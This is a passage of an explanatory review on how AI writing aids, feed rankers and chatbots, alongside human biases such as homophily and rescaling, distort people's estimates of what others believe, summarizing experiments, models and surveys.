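Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited or accepted its text. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The exaggeration fell further, to 3.4 points, when the AI generated several versions and a trained model chose the one it predicted would seem closest in extremity to the writer's own text. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version also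 fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Writers liked sounding clear and confident, and readers take confidence as a sign of strong opinions, so a company that fixed the distortion would risk making its product less popular.

This is better evidence than classifier scores because people gave the ratings. But it shows how readers see individual writers, not how they see the public. The writers also had little at stake. Someone posting under their own name in front of colleagues might check more carefully.

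Making posts more extreme would also mislead people differently from shifting them toward one side. Suppose half of a town's residents score 0.7 in their views on a bypass and the other half score 0.3. If AI rewrites their posts so that they score 0.75 and 0.25, the average remains 0.5 and neither camp looks larger, but the two seem further apart than they are.

Other evidence suggests that AI can make the views people express in writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use an AI model however they liked. Among those who relied on it heavily, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. Lighter users wrote essays much like those of the group without AI.

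Participants chose how much to use the AI, so those with no firm view may have let it do more of the work. Also, Röttger and colleagues always gave the AI the writer's position, whereas participants in the essay study could ask for an essay without stating one. AI may make a stated opinion sound stronger but give a noncommittal answer when no opinion is stated.

LinkedIn's move to proofreading may not prevent distortion either. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise student essays about self-driving cars, and found that the models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. The corrected version dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce them efficiently.

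### The AI as an invisible neighbour

A slight change to one post matters little. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what happens when people respond to one another's edited posts over and over again. They adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of social influence from 1990, in which people repeatedly average their starting opinion with the opinions around them. In each round,

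next opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' *perceived* opinions

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep on the opinion they started with. In the original model, people perceive their neighbours' opinions correctly. In the new version, an AI stands in between, and its simplest form is

perceived opinion = *m* × actual opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

The number ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it passes on unchanged. It pulls every other opinion towards that point, and does so more strongly when *m* is smaller. Putting the second equation into the first gives

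next opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ)*m* × neighbours' actual opinions + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*) × ν

The last term has the same form as the influence of a neighbour whose opinion is always ν, so the researchers call the AI an "invisible neighbor" of everybody in the network. With λ = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, people give 30% of the weight to their own starting opinion, 56% to their neighbours and 14% to the AI.

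Let the average opinion start at 0.5. The AI's edits raise the average post by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04, which is the *one-off bias*. People put a weight of 0.7 on what they read, so the average opinion rises by 0.028 in the first round. They then write from their new opinions, and the AI edits those posts too. Each further rise is 56% of the one before, so the total is 0.028 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …) = 0.028/0.44, or about 0.064. In general,

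long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

In the example, the factor is 0.7/0.44, or 1.59. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, so an error can grow even when nobody is more popular than anyone else.

The bias grows only when the factor exceeds 1, which happens when *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. In this example, that means stubbornness below about 0.44. If people put a weight of 0.6 on their starting opinions, the factor is 0.59 and the shift is 0.024, less than the one-off bias.

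The shift of 0.064 is in people's own views. Their misperception of one another shrinks over the same period. At the start, the true average is 0.5 and the posts suggest 0.54, a gap of 0.04. In the long run, the true average is 0.564 and the posts suggest 0.591, a gap of 0.027. The gap narrows because people's opinions have moved towards the false impression, much as the men at Princeton grew more comfortable with the drinking norm they had imagined. A survey taken late in the process would find a small perception gap and could miss most of the AI's effect.

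The researchers then simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follow links. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. A random 60% of users passed every post through the AI, and the researchers varied users' average stubbornness and the share who began in favour. For abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and it was largest when opinion started almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

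The 8.9 figure is the highest from many combinations of settings, and a high ratio does not imply a large shift. In the simple formula, the factor approaches 1/(1 − *m*) as stubbornness approaches zero. This limit is 5 when *m* is 0.8 and 20 when *m* is 0.95, so an AI that alters posts less has a larger multiplier. In both cases, the average cannot move past the AI's neutral point.

Nobody has observed such a shift on a real platform. The simulated users learn about an issue only from each other's posts, while real users also watch the news and talk to their families. The simulation also keeps the AI fixed, although developers might train later models on the edited posts. An experiment does support one step in the process. When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted ones moved readers' own views 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human-written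 ones did. But they measured the effect of a single reading immediately afterwards, and the simulated shift depends on such effects lasting and accumulating.

### How Grok explains posts about abortion

An AI can also change a message by explaining it to the reader. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the AI model Grok to add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited it with 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They used the instructions that X had published for the feature and collected five explanations of each post, with three claims per explanation. Another AI model sorted the resulting 1,170 claims into pro-choice, neutral and pro-life.

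When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. The *support bias* is the probability that a claim supports a pro-life post minus the probability that a claim supports a pro-choice one. Its estimated value was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Grok was also more likely to contradict pro-choice posts than pro-life ones, with a difference in probability of 0.04.

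X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers reran the test after removing each one in turn. Only one made a difference, the instruction to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. Pro-life posts may differ from pro-choice ones in ways that make Grok more likely to add supporting facts, but this cannot explain the guideline's effect, because the posts were the same in every run.

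The audit shows how easily a platform could produce such a lean, but it isn't evidence that anyone at X intended this one, since the guideline doesn't mention abortion. In the editing experiment, the models mostly moved posts in favour of abortion, while Grok, under X's instructions, leaned against it. Telling Gemma to support conservative views weakened its lean in favour of abortion, and stronger wording could reverse it. AI therefore doesn't distort in a single political direction, and a platform could often remove a lean by rewriting a sentence in the model's instructions.

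The audit covers a single topic and uses posts from 2016. Nobody asked readers how they interpreted the explanations. The original post also remains on the screen, so readers can compare it with the explanation, which they cannot do when a writing aid has changed a post before publication.

### Messages passed from one AI to another

Text increasingly goes through several AI systems before a person sees it. For example, one model might summarize a news report and another might rewrite the summary. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed texts through chains of 100 AI steps. At each step, Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous message and was told to share the important parts with the next AI. A last step addressed the message to a human reader.

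One of the texts attributed three perspectives on data privacy to people who held them. By the end of the chain, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained. Talk of frameworks and key principles had replaced phrases that report what some people think. This matters particularly for readers' estimates of what others believe, because a reader told that an issue "involves three considerations" no longer learns that anybody disagrees about it.

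Another text gave two arguments for and two against a university hosting a controversial speaker. The researchers had classed one argument on each side as strong and the other as weak. Across this text and a similar one about housing, the chains kept about as much of the arguments for as of the arguments against, but they lost more content from the weak arguments, which some people may nevertheless hold.

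About 200 people then read either the original text about the speaker or a relayed version. They rated how fairly the text presented both sides on a seven-point scale, and the original averaged 6.46, compared with 4.46 for the relayed version. Support for hosting the speaker averaged 4.84 among readers of the original and 4.71 among readers of the relayed version, a difference well within chance. But readers of the relayed version were less confident in their position and rated safety as more important.

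A news story is unlikely to pass through anything close to 100 identical steps in one model, though much of the loss in the privacy text came within the first 20. The question about fairness also doesn't measure how readers perceive public opinion. A summary of many people's comments could seem unbalanced because opinion is lopsided, and readers who notice that a text is one-sided may make allowances for it. They may be less wary of text that reads well. In a separate test with passages about artificial sweeteners, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that readers rated the relayed versions as more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or emphatic.

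## The view that people and their networks cause most of the error

The Princeton students whom Prentice and Miller studied misjudged one another even though software played no part. People who doubt that AI causes most of the error think we would be about as wrong today if feeds were unranked and nobody used chatbots to polish posts. They point to three human causes: people generalise from the few others they know, hear mostly from the few who speak up, and shift their guesses about any proportion toward the middle. Simple formulas describe these tendencies, so researchers can estimate how much error they would produce without AI.

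### Generalising from one's own circle

Hardly anyone has met a random sample of their country. People who have to guess how many of their compatriots are short of money can think of their friends, relatives and colleagues, and scale up. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012), in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, turned this idea into a model. Suppose a question has several possible answers, such as seven levels of income. For each level,

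estimate = average share per level + *s* × (share in own circle − average share per level)

With seven levels, the average share is 100/7, or 14.3%. The number *s*, between 0 and 1, sets how closely people's estimates follow their own circle. If 10% of someone's circle is at the lowest income level and *s* is 0.5, that person guesses about 12% for the country. People may smooth their estimates this way because their memories are noisy, because they know their friends are unusually alike, or because they start by assuming all levels are equally common.

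The researchers tested the model on a representative sample of 1,646 Dutch people, who answered questions about ten of their own characteristics, including income, health and stress at work. They also estimated how the whole adult population was spread across the seven levels. Three months later, 1,416 people did the same for their own circle, defined as adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. On all ten characteristics, the average description of these circles was closer to the truth than the average estimate of the population.

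The social sampling model also predicts that worse-off people will estimate hardship to be more common than better-off people will, because their friends are more likely to be worse off too. A rival model, in which people know the true distribution but report it with random error, predicts the same estimates from both groups. The social sampling model fitted the answers better for all ten characteristics among worse-off people, and for seven of the ten among better-off people.

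People seem to know their own social circles well. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin, in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends*, report that asking people about their social circles predicts elections better than asking them how they will vote. Most of the error arises when people extrapolate from their circles to everyone else.

Friends tend to resemble each other, a tendency called *homophily*. Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, studied how this affects estimates. Their measure is a ratio, unlike the perception gap, which is a difference:

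perception bias = minority's share of a person's contacts/minority's share of the population

A bias of 1 means the perception is accurate. Suppose a third of the population smokes, and a non-smoker has six contacts, one of whom smokes. The bias is (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5, so smokers look half as common as they are. If four of the six contacts smoke, the bias is 2.

In the simulated networks, newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links, and a setting controls how strongly they also prefer their own group. When people prefer their own group, the minority overestimates its own size and the majority underestimates the minority's size, which is false consensus. When people prefer the other group, both errors reverse.

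The researchers then surveyed 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea about attributes such as smoking and giving to charity. Participants reported whether they had each attribute, how many of their contacts had it, and how many people in their country did. In all three countries, false consensus was stronger among people whose contacts resembled them. But participants were the only source of information about their contacts, and someone who imagines that everybody smokes would overstate both figures. The model also failed for small minorities, whose size people often overestimated even when their contacts should have led them to underestimate it.

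Homophily alone can't explain an error that a whole population shares. Suppose everyone has the same number of contacts, 30% of people hold some view, and 60% of their contacts agree with them. The other 40% of their contacts are in the majority, so holders of the view make up 0.3 × 0.4/0.7, or 17.1%, of the majority's contacts. Across everyone, the average share of contacts who hold the view is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 17.1% = 30%, which is correct. The two camps' errors cancel, as with false consensus in general, so an error in one direction needs another source.

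### A few people post and many stay quiet

Unequal participation can cause that error. On social media, a small minority of users writes most of the political posts, while most people only read them. Lisa Oswald and four colleagues call this the *production-consumption gap* in a preprint that Iyer (2025) describes in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*. They compare the posts to the tip of an iceberg because readers can't tell from them how varied opinion is or which way the majority leans. Researchers who use posts to study public opinion can misjudge it too, and their published findings may spread the error to legislators and people who don't use social media.

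A feed can distort people's perception of what others believe even without a ranking algorithm. If it shows the newest posts first, someone who posts 20 times a day takes up 20 times as much space as someone who posts once.

The spiral of silence can add to this imbalance. In *Modelling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system*, Vilone and Polizzi (2023) simulated 5,000 people in a network with a few very popular members and no ranking. A minority of "contrarians" always stated their opinion. Everyone else held the opposite opinion, and either stated it or repeated what most of their contacts were saying. Those with weaker conviction conformed more often.

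In one version, contrarians had three contacts each and made up roughly a sixth of the population. The average private opinion was 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average opinion that people saw around them was slightly below 0.2. This is equivalent to 84% support looking like less than 60%. A small part of the difference, a distortion of about 5%, arose because people's contacts were unrepresentative of what everyone was saying, and the rest arose because people were not saying what they thought.

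This does not refute the majority illusion. Vilone and Polizzi measured the average impression rather than how many people saw a false majority. Contrarians with three contacts were not popular. When the researchers gave contrarians 50 contacts each, there were very few of them. The result also depends on the assumption that people readily repeat opinions they don't hold.

### Why guesses drift toward the middle

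In two polls in January 2022, YouGov asked Americans to guess the size of more than 40 groups. On average, they thought 30% of adults were gay or lesbian, when the true figure was about 3%. They underestimated large groups, putting Christians at 58% instead of 70%, and were most accurate about groups close to half the population, such as married people.

The respondents also thought that 34% of adults were left-handed, about three times the true share. Observers often blame fear or media coverage when people overestimate a minority, but these are unlikely to explain this error, since nobody campaigns against left-handed people. YouGov found broadly the same pattern when it asked 3,906 Americans about five groups in spring 2025.

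In *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) explain this as a general feature of how people estimate proportions. They propose that people think in odds on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 6% to 20% feels about as large as the step from 20% to 50%. When people are unsure of a group's size, they combine their impression of it with an expectation of how large a typical group is. This can be sensible. For example, someone who has never met a Cambodian American has good reason to suspect that their acquaintances are a poor sample, and to guess a little higher than their experience suggests.

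Let *p* be the true share, γ the weight people give it, and *m* the midpoint toward which they pull their estimates. Then

log-odds of estimate = γ × log-odds of *p* + (1 − γ) × log-odds of *m*

where the log-odds of *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the midpoint is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the formula becomes

estimate = *p*ᵞ/(*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)

A true share of 3% has log-odds of −3.48. Multiplying by a weight of 0.4 gives −1.39, which corresponds to odds of 0.25 to 1, or 20%. So a person with an accurate impression of a 3% minority would report it as 20%, even without having seen a biased sample.

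Landy and colleagues applied the formula to two surveys that others had used as evidence of public ignorance. One covered 11,527 people in 14 countries, and the other 38,339 people in 20 European countries. Allowing for rescaling cut the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey and from 9 to 5 in the second. People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, but most of these overestimates were smaller than the formula predicts for a group of that size. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. The formula explained the errors far better than attitudes to particular groups did, and people made the same errors when estimating how many people own a washing machine.

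Random guessing can have a similar effect. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, Navarro (2025) imagines that half of respondents know the right answer and the rest pick a number between 0% and 100% at random. The average guess for a group with a true share of 1% would then be about 25%. Navarro offers this only as an illustration, and it can't be the full explanation. If half of respondents were right, the median guess would be right too, but YouGov's median guesses for groups with a true share of 3% were between 22% and 28%. Lutz developed survey questions in Switzerland that also ask people how confident they are in their estimates, to separate mistaken beliefs from guesses.

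Rescaling and social circles can both affect the same estimate. In the YouGov polls, Black respondents estimated that 52% of American adults were Black, and other respondents estimated 39%. The true share was 12%. Both groups' estimates were too high, as rescaling predicts, and Black respondents' were higher, as one would expect if they know more Black people.

Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that rescaling can't fully explain overestimation. In their experiments, participants who saw grids with 45% Black faces estimated more than 50% on average. Rescaling pulls estimates toward 50%, so it can't explain why they went above it. Participants also overestimated a 25% Black minority more than a 25% White one. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that minority faces stand out and that rescaling probably contributes too. This matters for feeds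 because a ranker can affect what stands out.

Rescaling also leaves much of the climate gap unexplained. People in the 125-country survey estimated the share willing to pay at 43%, when it was actually 69%. With a weight of 0.4 and a midpoint of 50%, the formula turns 69% into 58%. No weight can turn a majority into a minority unless the midpoint is below 50%, and reaching 43% with the same weight would require a midpoint of about 27%. Rescaling therefore explains why rare views look common much better than it explains why popular views look unpopular.

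### How many Reddit users post toxic comments

Toxic comments on Reddit are a good test for the sceptics, because few people post them and nearly everybody overestimates how many do. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 1,090 Americans in total. They compared participants' estimates with an earlier analysis of Reddit, which found that 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. A comment counted as severely toxic if Google's classifier predicted that nine in ten people would find it hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. Participants' average estimate was 43% in the paper's summary and 41.5% in its pooled analysis.

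In the first study, participants also estimated how many Facebook users had shared false news. The last two columns of the table show what people would have answered if they had known the true share and only rescaled it toward 50%. The weight of 0.4 is the one used above, and 0.25 roughly reproduces the YouGov result, in which people guessed 30% for a true 3%.

| Group | True share | Average estimate | Rescaling alone, weight 0.4 | Rescaling alone, weight 0.25 |
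|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit accounts that posted a severely toxic comment | 3.1% | 41.5% | 20% | 30% |
| Facebook users who shared false news | 8.5% | 46.8% | 28% | 36% |
| Facebook users who shared ten or more false stories | under 0.5% | 36.5% | at most 11% | at most 21% |

For Reddit, the gap is about 38 points. Rescaling could explain 17 points with the higher weight and 27 with the lower, or between 45% and 70% of the gap. Lee, Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling may contribute. Using the lower weight favours the sceptics, because it already includes the effect of anything else that inflates estimates of minorities, such as the fact that they stand out.

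Participants might instead have had a looser definition of toxicity in mind. In the data, 20.6% of accounts posted a comment that at least seven in ten people would object to, and 33.1% posted one that at least five in ten would. The second study tested this by asking 185 people to judge which of 20 real Reddit comments the classifier had flagged. It had flagged half of them. Participants' average sensitivity (*d′*, which is zero for guessing) was 2.45, equivalent to about 89% correct answers for someone with no bias toward calling comments toxic or non-toxic, and they had almost no such bias. Yet they still thought that 45% of accounts had posted severely toxic comments, and all but eight of them overestimated the share. This makes a misunderstanding unlikely, although the test could miss confusion about borderline comments if most of the examples were clear cases.

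Another possibility is that people count posts instead of posters. The toxic accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments on Reddit, so each wrote about 16 times as many as the average other account. Participants in the first study guessed that toxic accounts made up 38% of users and wrote 38% of the content. They were nearly right about the content. Lee, Neumann and colleagues infer that people notice roughly how much toxicity there is but overestimate how many users produce it.

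Together, these human causes could account for the whole gap. Someone who mistook 33.3% for the share of accounts and then rescaled it with a weight of 0.4 would answer 43%. But that close match could be a coincidence. The 33.3% includes the harmless comments that toxic accounts wrote, so to arrive at it, readers would have to remember who wrote what.

In the first study, people who spent more time on Reddit or on social media in general were not significantly less accurate. This also supports the sceptics, since heavier users might be expected to be less accurate if feeds caused the error. But the study had only 295 participants and could have missed a modest relationship, and heavy users may also know more about who posts what.

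In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 611 people either to learn the true figures or to read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the United States. They were also better at recognising that other Americans, like them, wanted less harmful content online. The researchers had also expected their cynicism and general trust in people to change, but neither did. The correction also told participants that most people never share toxic content, so some of the improvement may come from reading good news rather than from correcting their estimates.

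The studies did not ask the same participants about an equally rare but harmless habit. If people also guessed that 40% of Reddit users post about beekeeping, toxic feeds would explain little of the error.

### What a ranker can add

AI can also contribute to the error, because a ranker can make each of the human causes worse. Software that recommends accounts similar to those a user already follows can increase homophily. A ranker that favours provocative posts can give the most active users an even larger share of readers' attention. According to Iyer, Oswald and her colleagues make this second argument themselves, warning against using the production-consumption gap to excuse platforms and suggesting that the visibility of extreme views may be the core problem.

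Some evidence suggests that people partly protect themselves from distortion online. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024) found in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling* that people give online contacts less weight than offline ones when they judge how common something is. Sceptics can also cite experiments in which changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds had little effect on users' political attitudes, but these attitudes are people's own views, not their estimates of others' views.

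Rescaling happens after people have seen a feed, so a ranker changes the impression that they rescale. If 3% of people hold a view and a ranker shows them ten times as often as everyone else, their apparent share rises to 24%. With a weight of 0.4, readers who assumed the feed was representative would report 38%, compared with 20% if they had seen a representative sample. The ranker would therefore account for 18 points of the 35-point gap between the reported and true shares, and the other 17 would exist without it.

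## The view that AI can give people a truer picture of one another

People who judge public opinion by their friends, or by a few vocal people online, often don't know the survey figures that already exist. A chatbot could supply those figures when people wonder what others think. A resident who guesses that 39 of the street's 100 households want speed bumps could ask and learn that a survey found 70 do. The resident would no longer need to generalise from a narrow circle, and would have less reason to move the guess toward half out of uncertainty. AI could also help less directly, by showing people views they did not expect or by keeping people who disagree talking to each other.

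AI can give people a truer picture of one another only if people revise their estimates of others' beliefs in response to what an AI tells them, and if what it tells them is accurate. Experiments provide much stronger evidence for the first condition than for the second.

### Meeting a chatbot from the other party

The most direct evidence comes from a US study, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans picked a political issue and wrote down their position, which GPT-4.1 condensed into a short statement they could correct. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with the statement, and how strongly they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. Most studies of political chatbots don't collect such estimates of other people's views.

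Each participant then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether it spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. Afterwards, participants repeated their ratings. The table shows how far apart they thought the two parties stood. Each "after" figure is the group's starting average plus its estimated change, and all figures are rounded.

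| Chatbot | Perceived distance between the parties, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, agrees | 47.7 | 49.4 | +1.7 |
| Own party, disagrees | 49.9 | 46.7 | −3.2 |
| Other party, agrees | 49.4 | 41.1 | −8.2 |
| Other party, disagrees | 51.2 | 51.5 | +0.2 |

Only the chatbots that broke with expectations made participants see the parties as closer together. An agreeable opponent made the other party seem about 11 points closer to the participant's own position than an agreeable ally did. A dissenting ally mainly made the participant's own party seem further away, by about 5 points. Participants' own views barely moved, making this a rare case in which researchers measured both kinds of belief and found a change only in people's estimates of what others believe.

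But the ratings don't show whether the new estimates were more accurate. Nobody asked a sample of Democrats and Republicans to rate the same statements, so the true distance is unknown. Moving from 49 to 41 was a correction if the parties stood 35 points apart, but a new mistake if they stood 49 points apart. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated how extreme and how uniform both parties are, which makes a correction more likely. Still, participants chose their own issues, and the overestimate may be large on some issues and absent on others.

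The chatbot's party and position were also paired at random, so its position carried no information about real partisans. A Democrat who opposed tariffs could meet a "Republican" chatbot that opposed them too, and the estimates would presumably have moved just as far if hardly any Republicans held that position. The same technique could therefore widen a perception gap as easily as narrow it. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a research instrument, not as a way of informing people, and their results better suit that use.

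On average, participants who met an unexpected combination rated the accuracy of the chatbot's portrayal of its party below the midpoint of the scale. Nearly half of those assigned a dissenting ally did not report that it had mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because it was so polite. An agreeable opponent had a somewhat larger effect among participants who correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

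When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, most of the differences had faded. But people who had talked to a dissenting ally still placed their own party about 4 points further from themselves than people who had talked to an agreeable one. This lasting effect might be the more useful one, since it concerns variety within a group. However, participants liked the agreeable ally best, and it did not make the parties seem closer together. A company that tuned its chatbot for user satisfaction would have little reason to offer the other kinds of chatbot.

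### Better sources and more mixed groups

AI might also improve people's estimates by changing whom they listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed true and false statements about subjects such as immigration and inflation. They could then revise their ratings after seeing answers from three other participants (the control group) or from two participants and a bot based on GPT-4o mini (the treatment group). The bot drew on a collection of news articles and adapted its argument to the news sources and style of reasoning that a separate model predicted the reader would prefer.

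On a five-point scale, people with the bot moved 0.35 points toward the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control group. About 70% of them chose to follow the bot at least once. They also chose more accurate humans to follow. Excluding the most accurate source each person followed, the average error of the remaining sources was 1.55 points for people with the bot and 2.02 for the control group. The effect did not depend on deception, since about half the people with the bot said afterwards that they had interacted with one.

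The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, so they tested its ability to pass on a correct answer but not to find one. They also had no comparison group with an impersonal bot, so they could not tell how much the personal approach contributed.

More importantly, these were beliefs about facts, and a person can become better informed about inflation while becoming worse at judging what others think about it. Whenever many people are wrong, sources chosen for accuracy are less representative of public opinion. Suppose 40% of a town believes a false rumour about the bypass. A resident who learns the truth and then follows mostly well-informed people might see the rumour in only 10% of posts and conclude that hardly anyone believes it.

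*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) examined whether AI could change the sample of opinions people encounter. The study involved 711 Americans in 80 sessions of 6 to 15 people. Each session discussed the political topic on which its members' opinions were most evenly spread. Participants talked in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds and could change groups as they went. Some received no help, while others received message suggestions from an AI that either supported the user's own stance or also considered the perspectives of other group members.

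Segregation by opinion fell significantly only when the AI took the other members' perspectives into account. Many participants used few or none of its suggestions, but conversations became more positive, and groups with mixed opinions held together better. The researchers detected no effect on segregation when they instead explained the same strategy to participants and left them to apply it. That comparison is weaker than the others because they tested the instructions in a separate experiment the following year.

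Mixing should help people whose friends mostly agree with them. In the earlier example of homophily, 30% of people held an opinion, and they made up 60% of one another's contacts but only 17.1% of everyone else's. If mixing lowers the 60% to 45%, the 17.1% rises to 23.6% (0.3 × 0.55/0.7), so both groups see a share closer to the true 30%.

But the two camps' errors already cancelled out, so the average across the whole population stays at 30%. Less segregation therefore brings the two camps' estimates closer together without closing a gap that both camps share, such as the one over climate action. To close a shared gap, an AI would have to change who speaks up or what they are willing to say. More positive conversation could help if it encourages doubters to speak, or hurt if the suggested wording leaves out their doubts. Huq and colleagues can't settle this because they measured who talked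 to whom, not what people thought others believed.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

A group can also misjudge opinion because some arguments never come up. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot to raise missing arguments. They asked 66 European experts in politics, academia and civil society about the use of AI in healthcare and listed the arguments in their answers. British participants then discussed the subject in groups of four or five for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

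In the first experiment, with 1,786 participants, groups without the bot raised an average of 14.7 different arguments, and groups with it raised 16.2, not counting the bot's own messages. In the second, with 2,611 participants, the averages were 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it. The bot worked best when it appeared as a moderator. In the second experiment, it had no significant effect on individual participants' arguments when it appeared as another member of the group. Labelling it as AI made no significant difference.

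Participants noticed the new arguments but did not find the discussion more representative. In the second experiment, they rated it 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations less representative in three of the four versions with a bot. In all four, they felt that people had less equal opportunity to contribute, although the actual balance of participation had not changed. The first experiment showed no drop in perceived opportunity and at most a borderline drop in perceived representativeness. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot interrupted short conversations with points that did not always fit, and that its list of expert and mainstream arguments left out fringe opinions.

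Part of the difficulty may be that a list of arguments shows which views exist, but not how many people hold them. The bot is as likely to raise an argument that persuades one person in a hundred as one that persuades half the country. A group that hears both may be better informed about the issue but no better at judging public opinion. Its judgment could even get worse if people assume that an argument must be common because a moderator mentioned it.

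### Predicting a misperception

None of these systems had to work out what the public thinks. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, gave models a task closer to that. Using the 125-country climate survey, they asked four models to predict each country's average estimate of how many people would give 1% of their income. They varied how much they told the models, from only the country's name to a full description that included its wealth, education, temperature and the true share of people willing to give.

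The table gives the average error in percentage points. For comparison, an ordinary statistical regression with the full information missed by 4.8 points.

| Model | Country name only | Name and true share | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |

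Claude did as well as the regression, which the researchers had fitted to the survey's own data. GPT-4o mini and Gemini became less accurate when given the true share, because they relied on it too heavily and so underestimated how much people misjudge one another. With full information, the average perception gap they predicted was about 15 points for GPT-4o mini and 14 for Gemini, while the real gap averaged 29 across countries. All four models were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries. On 24 questions about American climate policies, Llama's predictions were off by an average of 3.7 points, Claude's by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's by 17. Gemini gave no predictions.

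The models might have memorized the survey, which was public by the time Powdthavee and Geiger ran their tests. To check, they labeled one country's data with another country's name. A model relying on memorized answers should have answered for the named country, but the swap changed errors by less than a point. They also replaced high willingness figures with 15% and low ones with 75%. This raised GPT-4o mini's error by 5.3 points, Gemini's by 3.8 and Llama's by 1.6, which suggests that these models were using the figure. Gemini had the most recent training data and did worst, the opposite of what memorization alone would produce.

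These controls are less reassuring for Claude, the best performer. When the researchers reversed the willingness figures, its error rose by only 0.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance. If Claude had been reasoning mainly from those figures, reversing them should have made its predictions much worse. Powdthavee and Geiger say they cannot fully rule out that models remembered the results. They note that the national results appeared only in a chart and on an interactive website, which models trained on text would probably have missed. But the worldwide average of 43% was easy to find in text, and knowing it would help a model considerably.

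The researchers' regression explained about 59% of the variation between countries and missed by 4.8 points, which implies that countries typically lie roughly 4.8/√(1 − 0.59), or 7.5 points, from the average. Someone who answered "43%" for every country would miss by about that much, and no model did better when given only the country's name. The models' skill at telling countries apart appears mostly when they have more information, especially the true share.

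The models' task also differs from the one a user would set. Powdthavee and Geiger gave the models people's own views and had them predict those people's estimates of what others think. In the speed bump example, a model given the fact that 70 households want the bumps succeeds at this task if it correctly predicts that residents will guess 39. But a resident who asks how many neighbours want the bumps needs the real figure, 70. A model trained on how people talk about their neighbours might well answer 39, repeating the residents' mistake.

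A model that predicts misperceptions could help campaigners choose where to run a proper survey, because an error of 5 to 8 points is small compared with a gap of 29. Powdthavee and Geiger recommend this use, along with regular checks against real surveys.

### Imitation survey respondents

Most questions people have about their neighbours have never appeared in a survey. Some researchers hope to fill this gap by having models answer as if they were particular kinds of people, such as a Hispanic Catholic man with a graduate degree. They call a collection of thousands of such answers a silicon sample. If it matched the real public, a chatbot could estimate opinion on almost anything.

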